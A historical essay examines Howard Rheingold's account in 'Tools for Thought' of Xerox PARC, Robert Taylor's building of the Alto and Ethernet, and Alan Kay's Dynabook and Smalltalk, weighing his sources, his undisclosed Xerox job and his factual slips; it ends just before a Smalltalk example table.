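# Howard Rheingold on Xerox PARC, Alan Kay, Robert Taylor and the Dynabook

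## How did Howard Rheingold come to report on Xerox PARC?

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) was a laboratory that the copier company Xerox founded in California in 1970. In the early 1970s its researchers built the Alto, a computer for one person with a graphic screen, a mouse and a connection to a local network, and they used Altos daily for years before the public could buy anything comparable. Robert Taylor, who had earlier directed the computing office of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), recruited and led the computer scientists. Alan Kay ran a smaller group there and hoped for a notebook-sized computer, the Dynabook, which PARC never built in that form. Rheingold told both men's stories to general readers in chapters 10 and 11 of *Tools for Thought* (1985), a history of the idea that computers could help people think.

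Howard Rheingold was a writer in San Francisco who wrote about the mind and had no technical training. He told Jenkins (2012), in *How Did Howard Rheingold Get So "Net Smart"*, that he had written his undergraduate thesis in 1968 on electronic tools and human consciousness. He later became better known for *The Virtual Community* (1993), a book about life online.

### The book and its thesis

In the early 1980s, journalists were explaining the personal computer as the work of teenagers in garages. Rheingold thought these were good stories but the wrong ones. He traced the idea to a handful of researchers who wanted machines that would amplify thought and communication. In a preface to the online text, he wrote that it "did not spring full-blown from the mind of Steve Jobs", and he didn't credit the computer industry or orthodox computer science either. By his count, no more than five computer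 people in 1950 thought of their machines as anything more than devices for mathematical calculation.

Rheingold sorted his characters by generation. The "patriarchs", from Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, laid the foundations of computing. The "pioneers", J.C.R. Licklider (chapter 7), Douglas Engelbart (chapter 9), Taylor (chapter 10) and Kay (chapter 11), made computers something people could work with directly. The "infonauts" were younger people whose importance Rheingold was guessing at. Arango notes in *Tools for Thought*, a review of the book, that around chapter nine it shifts from history to reporting on people who were still active. Rheingold could therefore question his subjects for the PARC chapters, and they could shape what he wrote.

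The book failed at first. Simon & Schuster delayed it from autumn 1984 to spring 1985, closed its computer-book division on the day of publication and left the title off its order forms. MIT Press published a new edition in April 2000, with an afterword based on new interviews Rheingold held with Taylor, Kay and Engelbart in 1999.

### From ARPA to PARC

Programmers in the early 1960s rarely touched a computer. They punched their programs and data onto cards and handed the boxful to a data-processing center, where an administrator decided when to feed it to the machine. They got a printout back an hour, a day or a week later. Much of programming is finding small errors, so the wait under this system, called batch processing, limited how much programmers could write and how good it was.

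Time-sharing worked because computers are much faster than people. A computer can carry out millions of operations while a fast typist strikes one key, so it can switch among the tasks of 20, 50 or 100 people quickly enough that each feels they have it to themselves. Nobody was proposing a computer for each person, because the machines cost several million dollars, as Kay recalled in an interview for a television series. Time-sharing let programmers try part of a program, see the result and try again. They also began leaving messages for one another on the shared machine, which its designers had not planned.

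Licklider, an experimental psychologist at MIT, hoped this would bring more than convenience. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he looked forward to a partnership in which people would think as nobody had before and machines would take over work that no existing computer could do. He pursued this goal as director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office in the early 1960s, funding the time-sharing research that, in Rheingold's judgement, rebuilt computer science on a new level.

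Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wanted to use computers to extend people's power to think and solve problems together, which he called augmentation. He thought people would need new languages, methods and training as well as hardware and software. His group built NLS, the "oN-Line System", for writing, linking and sharing documents, and showed it publicly in 1968. That year, Licklider and Taylor's paper "The Computer as a Communication Device" described a research team's meeting at Engelbart's laboratory. The participants sat in one room, each looking at a display. They could call up diagrams and text, make private notes, and check a speaker's files while he was talking. Licklider and Taylor estimated that the team did in two days what would normally have taken a week.

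By then Taylor was running the ARPA office, which he had joined in 1965, at thirty-three, as deputy director. He spent much of his time traveling between the research groups it supported. Each group had its own time-sharing system, and the systems could not communicate. To connect them, Taylor began the ARPAnet in 1966, and it carried its first data in 1969. Planners at first expected to need one huge computer in the middle of the country to translate between incompatible machines. Wesley Clark, an engineer, suggested instead putting a small computer at each site to pass messages along. The messages traveled in packets, each carrying its own address, so no central machine had to direct the traffic. Citing Taylor, Rheingold told Zuegel in *Howard Rheingold on the past and present of virtual communities* that ARPA wanted its scientists to be able to run programs on one another's computers.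 He denied the popular story that ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear attack, though he said researchers at the RAND Corporation had worked on packet switching with nuclear war in mind.

Taylor called the heads of his ARPA projects together every year, asked them hard technical questions and made them argue in front of him. He started similar meetings for their graduate students, including Kay. ARPA "funded people rather than projects", Kay told Rheingold, and the same people kept turning up at different laboratories. So when Xerox went looking for staff, it found a community whose members already knew one another, and Taylor knew nearly all of them.

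Xerox's motives were vague. In late 1969 its chairman, Peter McColough, told a meeting of financial analysts that the company would develop "the architecture of information". IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* repeats a legend that McColough then told his head of research to start a laboratory to find out what that meant. (Rheingold has McColough promising to make Xerox "the architect of information". The difference is small, but it suggests that Rheingold's quotations may not be exact.) Xerox put the laboratory in Palo Alto to be near Stanford University and SRI. But the researchers were then nearly 5,000 kilometers from the company's management in Rochester, New York, according to Scientific American's *Getting Personal*, and the distance made it harder for the two sides to agree.

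Rheingold gives a political explanation for why ARPA's researchers were free to join Xerox PARC. Opposition to the Vietnam war was growing, critics in Congress were attacking "frivolous research", and the Mansfield Amendment, which he dates to 1970, required ARPA to fund only work with an immediately obvious use in defense. Around 1971 Kay, then at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, noticed that the best of his old ARPA friends were appearing at PARC, a new institution little more than a mile away. The explanation fits Taylor less well, since he left ARPA in 1969, before Rheingold's date for the amendment. Taylor had come to oppose the war and thought the network nearly finished, and he spent a year at the University of Utah before joining Xerox. Mathieson, in *Parc life*, adds that Xerox was hiring during a recession in which other employers were laying people off. The two explanations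 are compatible.

### The job at PARC

Around 1982 Rheingold was working for the Institute of Noetic Sciences, which studies consciousness. Using the institute's computer, he had just discovered how useful a word processor could be to a writer. He then came across an article on the personal computer that Kay had published in *Scientific American* in 1977, and decided that Xerox PARC, where Kay had written it, must be the most interesting place on earth.

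Rheingold has described what happened next several times. In an article for the institute's quarterly, Rheingold (1998) briefly recounts that he discovered PARC in 1983 and talked its managers into hiring him to help their scientists write for publication. Every week or so, somebody called him in. He asked the scientists to explain their work, wrote a draft from the transcript and whatever they had on paper, and came back to hear what was wrong with it.

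Rheingold gave his fullest account in a written interview on the WELL, an early online community, which appears in Castellani, Rheingold and Hafner's *Howard Rheingold* (2000). He said he repeatedly begged PARC's public relations department for work, but it had none. Then one weekend the department found that an executive of a company Xerox owned had to give a big presentation the following week and had no speech. It asked Rheingold to learn all about impact printers and write one by Monday. He did, and other jobs followed. One was to help Jim White and Yogen Dalal with a paper on protocols for the Ethernet, PARC's local network. He compared that job to being asked to write in Greek.

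In this telling, Rheingold also had a second arrangement, which he left out in 1998. He persuaded the public relations staff that PARC was full of good stories, and they agreed that he could go and find them and that Xerox would place the results in magazines. He described the same arrangement on The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 61*, but didn't mention the scientists' papers. These versions don't conflict, and he may well have done both kinds of work. But helping an engineer finish a technical paper is a service to the engineer, while looking for attractive stories that the company will offer to magazines is publicity. Rheingold met Taylor while looking for such stories.

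*Tools for Thought* grew from that meeting. Taylor told Rheingold stories about the research of the 1960s and 1970s, and Taylor's papers led him to Engelbart, whom he interviewed in 1983 and never stopped admiring. He went back to Babbage, Turing and von Neumann only afterwards, to show where the pioneers had come from, so the book reverses the order of his research. It traces a line from Licklider and Engelbart to PARC that Rheingold first heard about from Taylor, who was part of it.

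The job gave him access that a visiting reporter would have struggled to get. He could wander around the building and use an Alto for his own writing. He thought using the Alto was worth a drive of forty minutes or more each way, because his machine at home had nothing like its screen or mouse. Probably few people outside computer science had ever worked on one. When he wrote that such a machine changed what a writer could do, he was drawing on his own experience.

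Xerox was paying Rheingold, and he did not tell his readers so. In chapter 10 he enters Taylor's office as an observer would, noting that the Alto's screen is sharper than those he is used to. He does not mention working for Xerox in that chapter, in chapter 11, or in the opening chapter that introduces both men. In the acknowledgements he thanks Taylor and Engelbart for their "generous and patient assistance" but does not name Xerox. He later talked freely about the job. In Edge's *Digerati* (1996) he accepted that a newspaper's technology editor should keep clear of influence from the industry's lobbyists, and said that wearing a "journalist's hat" brought ethical duties. Readers in 1985 could not have applied that standard to him, because he had not told them about the job.

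Other reporters were approaching PARC without such ties. IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Woodward and Bernstein At Xerox Parc* reports that in 1985 nobody had yet told a cohesive story of the laboratory's work in the 1970s, and that the magazine's writers came to it from a series of inside accounts of engineering companies, "warts and all". Rheingold's chapters contain little criticism of the researchers. He reports a "model-utopian feeling" from everyone he met at PARC, down to the janitors and security guards. Yet he is hard on Xerox, the company that paid him, and writes that its top management failed to comprehend the ten-year lead its own laboratory had given it. If his position biased his judgement, it did so in favour of Taylor and the scientists, who had given him their time, and not the executives in Rochester. Chapter 11 is a little cooler about Kay, whom he does not thank. It ends with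 an unnamed Apple programmer's complaint that it gets tiring to hear Kay say, for the third time, that PARC had already done something in 1974.

### What he saw, heard and read

Rheingold saw PARC in 1983. He could describe Taylor's office, the overlapping windows on the Alto's screen, the bicycles and bean-bag chairs in the cubicles, and the odd building dug into a hillside, with its main entrance on the top floor. He saw Taylor at work there only briefly, because Taylor resigned from Xerox that autumn. Kay had already left, and Rheingold first met him at the games company Atari, so he never saw Kay's group at PARC or the children who tried its software. Rheingold's memory of small details is also imperfect. In 1998 he described the Alto's mouse as having two buttons, and in 2000 he said it had three.

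Rheingold depended on what people told him about the years when the important decisions were made. Taylor was recalling events at ARPA from fourteen to eighteen years earlier, and the planning of the Alto from about a decade earlier. In Chapter 10, Rheingold quotes only one other member of the PARC staff from conversation, the computer scientist Dan Swinehart. Some of Taylor's recollections concern rivals. For instance, Rheingold prints his claim that IBM ignored ARPA's time-sharing work, panicked when General Electric took it up, and rushed out a system that "bombed", but includes no comment from IBM.

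Published papers support only some of what both chapters say. Of the nine notes to chapter 10 in Rheingold's list of sources, seven refer to Licklider and Taylor's 1968 paper and two to a 1982 article by the designers of the Star, the office computer that Xerox developed from the Alto. None refers to a document from PARC's first decade. Chapter 11 is closer to the written record, since seven of its eleven notes refer to Kay's 1977 *Scientific American* article and one to a paper he wrote that year with his colleague Adele Goldberg. The notes to chapter 10 misdate Licklider and Taylor's paper to 1978, but the chapter itself gives the correct year, which *In Memoriam*, a reprint in Licklider's memory, confirms. The copy of chapter 10 on Rheingold's own website is missing the long quotations from the papers he relied on, so several sentences end in a colon with nothing after it.

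## How did Robert Taylor's laboratory come to build the Alto?

Robert Taylor was a psychologist, not an engineer or a programmer, and could not have designed the Alto himself. (Rheingold adds that he majored in philosophy, but Taylor calls it one of his minors in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008).) While working on a master's thesis in the 1950s about how people locate sounds, he went to his university's computer center for help with a long statistical calculation. When the staff explained batch processing, he refused to punch the cards and did the sums on a desk calculator. A year or so later, he read Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" and took it as the answer to his complaint about batch processing.

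### Managing through argument

Taylor told Rheingold that his rule at ARPA was to fund people with a good chance of advancing information processing "by an order of magnitude", or tenfold. He was poorly placed to judge their technical disputes himself, which helps explain why he had them argue in front of him at his yearly meetings. He found that they communicated more often and more usefully afterwards because they had got to know one another.

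He used the same method on his own superiors at PARC. His researchers wanted a PDP-10 from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Xerox had just bought Scientific Data Systems, a DEC competitor, and PARC's director, George Pake, expected the laboratory to take that company's Sigma 7. Taylor told the Computer History Museum that he asked Pake to invite the Sigma 7's designers and to sit in while the researchers questioned them. By his account, the researchers knew the machine better than its designers did, and Pake gave way. The staff then built their own copy of the PDP-10 to avoid embarrassing Xerox by buying from DEC. They called it MAXC, with a silent C, after Max Palevsky, the head of Scientific Data Systems.

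Rheingold writes of PARC that "You don't run an outfit like that as much as you mediate it". Charles Thacker, who designed much of the Alto's hardware, similarly recalls in *Personal Distributed Computing* that the Computer Science Laboratory had no permanent groups. Researchers moved between projects, so exciting projects attracted help and dull ones withered. James Mitchell, another researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that the staff called this "Tom Sawyering": somebody started painting a fence and tried to persuade the others to join in.

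They also agreed to build things they would use every day. Thacker reasoned that people who depend on their own electronic mail or text editor soon find out whether its design is any good, which a demonstration of a "toy" system cannot show. According to Kay, the founders took a "blood oath" never to build a system that they hadn't engineered for 100 users.

Taylor could also be tougher than the mediator Rheingold describes. Rheingold writes only that Taylor "hired" Larry Roberts to manage the ARPAnet project, but in the oral history Roberts keeps refusing the job through most of 1966. Taylor then got the head of ARPA to telephone Roberts's employer, Lincoln Laboratory, which received 51 percent of its money from ARPA, and suggest that it would be in everybody's interest for Roberts to accept. PARC's researchers had a great deal of freedom, but in his laboratory there, and later at DEC, Taylor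 asked researchers every few years to sort their colleagues into four quarters by merit. If several of them put the same person in the bottom quarter, he tried to find that person another job.

### From human functions to a machine

Taylor told Rheingold that the group discussed what its members wanted to do with a computer before discussing hardware. They first considered that people take in a great deal through their eyes, so the machine needed a powerful graphic screen. "The eyeball is where your bandwidth to the human is," Taylor said in 2008.

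Taylor also held that people find it easier to see a thing and point at it than to remember a command and type it, so the group adopted Engelbart's mouse. Taylor had helped fund its development in the early 1960s, when he managed display research at NASA. Larry Tesler, a skeptic at PARC, tried to prove that cursor keys were better. He told IEEE Spectrum that he brought in people who had never seen a computer and had them edit text with the keys for an hour. After two minutes with the mouse, they never touched the keys again. Tesler's test supports the choice of the mouse, but it is weaker evidence for Taylor's premise, because moving a cursor with keys is also a way of pointing.

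The veterans of time-sharing insisted on a computer that "didn't run faster at night". A shared machine slowed down when many people were using it, so they had got used to doing their serious work in the small hours. If everybody had a computer, one person's work would not delay another's, though each computer would have a lower top speed than a shared machine. In *Why Alto*, the memo he wrote to justify building a batch of Altos, Lampson (1972) expected the machine to beat even a lightly loaded PDP-10 on most problems. Thacker conceded in 1986 that it was not fast even by the standards of its time. Its advantage was that users could predict how long a task would take.

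Finally, people often work in groups. Taylor did not want personal computers to isolate their owners, and the staff did not want to lose the community they had found on shared machines and the ARPAnet, so they needed a network to connect the Altos.

In 1970 Taylor proposed that the laboratory work on a set of small, linked computers with displays, but his best engineers resisted the idea for two years. Thacker and Butler Lampson, who had both come from the Berkeley Computer Corporation, replied that PARC first needed a dependable shared computer and some practice in making hardware. By Taylor's account, they did not understand what he was talking about. They built MAXC instead, and he later agreed that this had been good. The project gave PARC local suppliers, a workshop for making prototypes quickly and a memory board design that they reused in the Alto.

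The money for the first Altos came from outside Taylor's laboratory. In September 1972 Lampson and Thacker asked Alan Kay whether he had any, and Kay said he had about $250,000 set aside for other equipment. Lampson asked, "How would you like us to build you a computer?" In a memo that December, Lampson proposed making 10 to 30 machines. He wrote that the original motive was Kay's need for 15 to 20 "interim Dynabooks" for his research on education. He also listed uses for the rest of PARC, including office systems, graphics and network experiments. He wanted to test the laboratory's theories about cheap, powerful personal computers as well, and to find out why if they were wrong.

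Thacker and Ed McCreight started work on the Alto on 22 November 1972. A Xerox executive had said that a project of this size would take 18 months, and Thacker bet that he could do it in three. On 1 April 1973, a little over four months after the start, a colleague found McCreight in the basement with the words "Alto lives" in the corner of a screen.

Rheingold writes that Taylor and his group had used the Alto since 1974. This is right for everyday use, but the first machine ran in 1973. PARC built nine more prototypes that year, and a Xerox group in Los Angeles delivered the first production machines between May and September 1974. Even then, the researchers used MAXC for mail, printing and storing files. Rheingold's total of 1,500 Altos is close to Thacker's estimate of 60 machines of the original design and about 1,500 of a later one. Taylor said in 2008 that Xerox had built between 4,000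 and 5,000, but the transcript's editors corrected him in a note citing Thacker's estimate.

Rheingold calls the Alto "the first personal computer", but whether it was depends on the definition. *Alto* (Thacker and McCreight, 1974) uses the term for a machine that one person does not have to share and that can meet all of that person's computing needs. Taylor thought the LINC was arguably the first. Wesley Clark had designed the LINC, a laboratory computer about the size of a small refrigerator, in the early 1960s.

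### Half a million dots

A bit-mapped display gives each dot on the screen its own bit of the computer's memory, with one value for black and the other for white. A program can draw any letter, line or picture by changing the bits. The Alto's screen stood upright like a sheet of paper and was 606 dots wide and 808 high, or 489,648 dots in all. At eight bits to a byte, a full screen needed 61,206 bytes.

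Few computers of the time could have spared so much memory. Rheingold compares the Alto's main memory with that of machines the public could buy later, giving the sizes in K (units of 1,024). The table uses his figures for the other machines and Thacker's for the Alto.

| Computer | Main memory | Share of one Alto screen it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Altair, 1975 | 256 bytes | 0.4% |
| First Apples, 1977 | 8K bytes | 13% |
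| IBM personal computer, 1981 | 16K bytes | 27% |
| Alto, 1974 | 128K bytes | all of it, twice over |

Rheingold gives the Alto only 64K of memory. That figure is correct in 16-bit words, the unit used in Lampson's memo and Taylor's oral history. Each word is two bytes, so a reader who takes the figure as bytes will think the Alto had half the memory it did. With only 64K bytes, the Alto would have had about 4K left for programs and text once the screen was full. Rheingold's 256K for the upgraded Alto is also a count of words, equal to 512K bytes. He says the Star's 512K was twice as much, but if that figure is in bytes, the two machines had the same amount.

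The screen used nearly half of the memory and two-thirds of its bandwidth, and each instruction took three times as long while the display was running. Programmers saved memory by having the standard text editor store nothing for the white bands between lines and paragraphs, which cut the screen's share to about 50,000 bytes.

Taylor told Rheingold that they were willing to pay for this because they all understood that the Alto's main memory, which might cost $7,000 in 1974, would cost about $35 ten years later. To fall 200-fold in that time, the price would have to halve about every 16 months.

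This forecast calls for caution because Taylor was recalling it in 1983, when he had already seen nine of the ten years of prices. His starting figure is also high. Lampson's memo put the whole machine at about $10,500, split roughly equally between the disk, the memory and everything else, so the memory would have cost about $3,500. To fall from $3,500 to $35 in ten years, the price would have to halve about every 18 months.

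Thacker's recollection is harder to reconcile with Taylor's "we all understood". Thacker called the Alto's provision for memory "a fairly serious error", saying the designers had not realized how quickly semiconductors would improve or how long people would keep using the machine. A 16-bit address can identify only 65,536 words, so programs had trouble using the extra memory that PARC added later. The designers clearly expected computing to become cheap. In a 1972 editorial, Lampson predicted that within five years a computer comparable to a large IBM 360/65 might cost $500 to make. But if they had counted on a 200-fold fall in the price of memory, they would probably have designed the Alto to address more of it.

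### The Ethernet

When the Alto's designers began work, they knew it would need a network but not what kind. Separate wires from a central point to each machine would have been too slow for large files. A cable with many parallel wires would have been fast but awkward to install. They settled on a single coaxial cable, like those used for cable television, and borrowed a method from the Aloha network, which linked computers in Hawaii by radio.

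In the original Aloha scheme, a station sent each packet as soon as it was ready. If two stations transmitted at once, they spoiled each other's packets, and this wasted much of the channel's capacity. On the Ethernet, a computer waited until the cable was clear before transmitting. While it transmitted, it compared the signal on the cable with the one it was sending. If they differed, another machine was transmitting too, so both stopped and each waited a random time before trying again, which made a second collision unlikely. The network could carry 2.94 million bits per second, and in later measurements, a large network rarely used more than a tenth of its capacity.

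In the chapter, Rheingold calls Robert Metcalfe "the man responsible for the creation of the Ethernet" and does not mention David Boggs, who built it with him. Kay gave Thacker more of the credit. He told IEEE Spectrum that Thacker had described coaxial cable as "captive ether", and that the basic scheme was settled before Metcalfe and Boggs arrived and "sweated for a year" to make it work. Lampson's memo of December 1972 partly supports Kay's account. In it he proposed an "Aloha-like" packet network with "a coax as the ether", five months before Metcalfe first used the name Ethernet. Boggs did not come to PARC until March 1973, but Metcalfe had been there since the middle of 1972 and could have contributed to the idea. He and Boggs certainly turned it into a working network, and by the end of 1973 the prototype Altos were exchanging packets.

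The designers had also assumed that linked Altos would be enough. They soon found that they needed servers, shared machines on the network that did jobs such as printing and storing files. In Rheingold's account, the servers look like part of the original plan.

### Who deserves the credit

Thacker's name appears once in chapter 10, in a list of eleven talented people. Lampson is in the same list, and appears again when Dan Swinehart recalls that Lampson and Metcalfe called for a network from the day the Alto was proposed. Readers could easily conclude that Taylor had the ideas and his staff carried them out.

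Thacker divided the work differently, saying that Lampson, Kay and Taylor had mainly shaped the design and that he had turned their vision into hardware. He designed the processor, the memory system and the circuits that drove the display, while McCreight designed those for the disk. To keep the machine simple, they had the processor switch among as many as sixteen tasks, often within a few microseconds. The processor could then do most of the work of running the display, the disk and the network, so each needed only about sixty chips of its own. Thacker and McCreight thought they had invented this arrangement. When Clark heard this on a visit to PARC, he offered to send them some reading, because he had used the same arrangement in the 1950s in a computer called the TX-2.

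The participants disagreed about who the Alto's main contributors were. Kay described the machine as the "vector sum" of what Lampson, Thacker and he himself had wanted, and did not mention Taylor. According to a biographical note to Lampson (1988), in *Personal Distributed Computing*, the Association for Computing Machinery gave its 1984 Software Systems Award jointly to Lampson, Thacker and Taylor, but not to Kay. Taylor told the Computer History Museum that Lampson probably deserved more credit than anybody else for the whole system's architecture, and that perhaps fifty people had made significant contributions. He was less sure what Kay had contributed, but remembered that Kay had helped to pay for it.

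Taylor's rank was also lower than Rheingold implies. Rheingold writes that Taylor recruited "fifty or sixty" people to the Computer Science Laboratory by 1971 and led it for thirteen years. Thacker counted about fifteen researchers at the end of its first year, and its manager from 1971 to 1976 was Jerome Elkind, whom Taylor had recruited for the post. Taylor said he had declined to be the official head because he did not want to spend his time with Xerox executives, and that this suited Pake, who thought the head should have a doctorate. Around 1976, while Elkind was away on another assignment, some researchers asked Pake not to bring him back. They then told Taylor he might as well take the title, since he was running the place anyway. If they were right, Rheingold is fair to say that Taylor led the laboratory for thirteen years, although Taylor did not hold the post for all of that time.

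Taylor recruited Kay to PARC, but Kay never worked under him there. Kay's Learning Research Group belonged to the neighboring Systems Science Laboratory. Rheingold lists Kay among PARC's "computer science founders" and does not explain that there were two laboratories. The distinction matters because Kay paid for some of the first Altos from his budget, and his research gave Lampson a reason to ask for more.

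### Why Taylor left

Rheingold covers Taylor's resignation in the fall of 1983 in one sentence, in a list of people who left PARC as Xerox fell behind and younger companies recruited its staff. Taylor had given up hope that Xerox would do much with his laboratory's work, but in the oral history he also describes a quarrel over money and authority.

Computer research received less than a third of PARC's budget, although Taylor thought it far more productive than the rest. Robert Spinrad, who by then ran PARC under Pake, came to agree and proposed gradually shifting money toward computing. Pake, a physicist, rejected the plan. He gave half of PARC to another physicist, William Spencer, and later put Spencer in charge of all of it. Spencer refused a raise that Taylor had recommended for Boggs, and told Taylor that Lampson was "not very smart". He then sent Taylor a letter of instructions, including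 one for a meeting early every Monday morning, and forbade him to show the letter to anyone.

Taylor wrote a reply, announced his resignation at the laboratory's weekly meeting and left the building. Somebody then read both letters aloud. Spencer asked the researchers what they wanted him to do, and someone at the back of the room told him to quit.

This account is Taylor's own, given twenty-five years later, and he admitted he could not remember the exact order of events. His summary is also the only source here for Spencer's complaints that Taylor had not trained a successor or helped move his laboratory's technology into the rest of Xerox. Most of the former staff who spoke to IEEE Spectrum in 1985 gave more general reasons for the departures of the early 1980s, such as the natural course of their careers and frustration at seeing other companies sell what PARC had already built.

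Lampson and Thacker followed Taylor to DEC, and by Taylor's count a dozen people had moved from his old laboratory to his new one by the start of January 1984. Rheingold reports that Taylor was assembling a team at DEC that year and that some of its key members had worked at PARC, but he doesn't mention the quarrel.

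## What did Alan Kay want the Dynabook to do for children's thinking?

Alan Kay wanted children to find out how things work by building models of them on their own computers. Rheingold introduces him as a boy who could read at two and a half and nearly failed eighth grade, mainly for insubordination. Kay later worked for ten years as a jazz and rock guitarist. Books and musical instruments had been his favorite toys, and he never understood why no single medium could handle both sounds and symbols.

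### From Sketchpad to LOGO

Kay started graduate school at the University of Utah in the fall of 1966. The department's chairman, David Evans, gave him Ivan Sutherland's thesis on Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen. Kay told Rheingold that Sketchpad "obeyed laws that you wanted to be held true". To make a square, the user drew one line, copied it three times and joined the four lines at their ends. The user then specified that one angle was 90 degrees and all the sides were equal, and Sketchpad moved the lines to fit. Users could also fill the screen with copies of a master drawing, and when they changed the master, every copy changed too.

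Kay found a pile of tapes on his desk with a note saying they held a version of Algol and asking him to get it working. The manual made little sense, so he and another student unrolled 80 feet of program listing down a hallway and crawled over it. They discovered that the language was actually Simula, a Norwegian language for simulations. A Simula programmer wrote a general description, and the computer made independent copies from it, much as Sketchpad did with its master drawings. Kay began to wonder why programmers didn't divide a computer into thousands of little computers, each simulating something useful.

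From 1967 to 1969 Kay worked with an engineer, Ed Cheadle, on a tabletop computer called the FLEX machine. It was technically advanced, but "users found it repellent to learn", chiefly because of its programming language. In the terms Kay used with Rheingold, FLEX had turned out to be like a violin, which only a few talented people can play, rather than a pencil, which anybody can use for anything from learning the alphabet to drawing.

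Kay recalls in *The Early History of Smalltalk* that he found Simula before he designed FLEX, and that FLEX borrowed from it. So he already had one of his best ideas about programming when he designed FLEX, a machine that people disliked using. Rheingold describes FLEX before Simula, which may lead readers to think that Kay found Simula after FLEX had disappointed him.

Late in 1968 Kay visited Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who had spent five years in Switzerland with the psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that children learn much as scientists do, by forming theories and testing them, and that adults mistake these experiments for play. Papert and his colleagues had designed a programming language, LOGO, to give children more to experiment with. In LOGO a child steers a "turtle", either a small robot with a pen or a triangle on a screen. To draw a square, children imagine being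 the turtle and work out that they must go forward and turn right 90 degrees, four times. A child who wants a triangle may try turning 60 degrees at each corner, get half a hexagon, and work out from the drawing that the turn should be 120. Papert wanted children to treat such a mistake as a "bug" to find and fix rather than as a wrong answer.

Kay said that seeing LOGO was "like a light going on in my head", and that he knew he would never again design a program that was not set up for children. That summer he had also seen an early flat-panel display, a one-inch square of glass and neon gas. He calculated that the electronics of the FLEX machine would fit on the back of such a screen by the late 1970s or early 1980s. To find out how such a computer would feel to hold, he made a cardboard model and weighted it with lead pellets. He decided the computer had to weigh less than two pounds.

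### Two children and a sun

Kay, by then at PARC, wrote *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972) for a computing conference in Boston. The paper begins with a story about two nine-year-olds, Beth and Jimmy, who are lying on the grass in a park, playing a game called Spacewar on their connected Dynabooks. Beth wins and complains that the game is too easy. Jimmy points out that in real space her ship would be in orbit around the sun, so they decide to add a sun to the game.

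Beth wrote the program for her ship, so she can change it. She knows that pressing the thrust button adds speed in the direction the ship is pointing, and she reasons that falling toward the sun must be similar. On her first attempt the ship flies all over the place. Jimmy sees that the extra speed has to be toward the sun wherever the ship is, but neither knows how to program that. Their teacher sees that they need only a hint and sends them to the school library's files, which they can search from the Dynabook.

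Beth finds that the problem becomes easy if she puts the sun at zero and keeps subtracting a little from the ship's horizontal and vertical speeds, depending on where it is. The ship's horizontal position is positive to the right of the sun and negative to the left, so the subtraction pulls the ship back toward the sun from either side. The same rule works vertically. Without a lesson, she has found a use for a coordinate system. (Kay does not give her exact formula. If the amount subtracted is proportional to the distance, the ship will orbit, but the pull will get stronger farther out, whereas real gravity gets weaker.) Then she beats Jimmy until she is bored and goes back to a poem she has been writing.

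Drawing on Piaget and Papert, Kay believed that a young child's knowledge is a collection of working methods that need not be consistent with one another, and he thought a computer program was an almost ideal way to express such knowledge. He also thought that schools made children practice skills for years before they could do anything with them. Papert's pupils, by contrast, needed multiplication right away to change the size of their drawings. Kay admitted that there was as much evidence for the pessimistic view, that children need repetition to learn, as for his own. He argued for optimism anyway because he thought children tend to live up to what adults expect of them.

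The machine in the paper was no larger than a notebook and weighed less than four pounds. Its screen could show at least 4,000 print-quality characters, and its removable storage held about 500 book pages. Kay hoped it could sell for $500. He counted 21 chips at $14 each, or $294 for the electronics, and conceded that this figure had "very little credibility". Schools were spending $90 to $95 a year on books for each pupil, so a Dynabook that replaced the books for 40 months would save about $300. He later said he saw this as a "trojan horse", because it would be easier to get the machine into schools as a substitute for textbooks than to explain to school boards what was good about it.

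No suitable flat screen existed in 1972, though Kay thought one was possible. In 1992 he was writing on a five-pound notebook computer that sold for under $700 by the end of that year. He judged that it exceeded the Dynabook in quantity in some ways, but in quality was "not quite there yet".

### A medium that can imitate other media

In the 1972 paper, Kay defined a tool as something that helps a person work on a medium. He hoped that a personal computer would be a medium and come with a set of tools. The difference mattered to him because it affected when children should learn to use a computer. He thought of Engelbart's NLS as a vehicle, and people can wait until high school to learn to drive. But children need to learn to read and write earlier than that, and if the computer was a medium like reading and writing, young children had to be able to use it.

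Kay and his colleague Adele Goldberg called the Dynabook a "metamedium" in a March 1977 article, which they condensed from a longer Xerox PARC report, *Personal Dynamic Media*. A computer can simulate anything that someone can describe in enough detail, including a printed page, a musical score or an animated film. It can therefore stand in for any other medium, as long as people can easily put things in and look at them. Unlike paper, it can also respond to the reader, for example by showing what happens when they change a number in a formula. Kay and Goldberg's group thought only a teacher had been able to respond to a learner in this way before.

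The group could not predict what every architect, doctor, musician and child would want from a metamedium, and thought that trying to would produce a "disastrous feature-laden hodgepodge". It preferred to offer something like paper or clay, with some ready-made tools and an easy way to make more. This made programming essential to the Dynabook, since owners who could not program it would be limited to tools somebody else had thought of.

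They also concluded that each user would need several hundred times the computing power that an adult typically got from a time-sharing system. Rheingold reports this as several hundred times the power of the most sophisticated time-sharing computers. He mistakes one person's share of a machine for the whole machine, which makes the Dynabook sound much further out of reach than the group thought it was.

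Rheingold is clearer on why simulation could help children think. Scientists usually observe nature first and then look for laws that explain what they saw. With a simulation, a child can start by stating the laws of an imaginary world and then watch what follows from them, as Beth does. If the ship behaves oddly, the child learns something about those laws, but somebody still has to observe the real world to find out whether it obeys them.

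Kay called a machine of this kind a "fantasy amplifier". He told Rheingold that a fantasy is "a simpler, more controllable world", and that people who practice controlling a simple world can learn to manage the world outside it. This made him take video games seriously, and Rheingold thinks it was the most likely reason he went to Atari.

### A box named Joe

Kay designed the programming language Smalltalk in the summer of 1971, but the version he calls the first real one came out of a bet a year later. In September 1972 he boasted to two colleagues, Ted Kaehler and Dan Ingalls, that he could define the most powerful language in the world in a page of code. He came in at four every morning to work on it, and after about eight days he had a version that seemed to work. A few days later, Ingalls had it running on a small computer. Rheingold calls Smalltalk Kay's "new programming language",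 but Kay wrote that it belonged more to the people who made it work, and that Ingalls was the central figure for most of its development.

A Smalltalk program consists of objects that send one another messages. Each object has its own memory and belongs to a class, which determines the messages it can understand. Goldberg taught this with a class of squares called "box". The table follows one box, Joe, through three instructions from the Xerox PARC report, with a few punctuation marks omitted.

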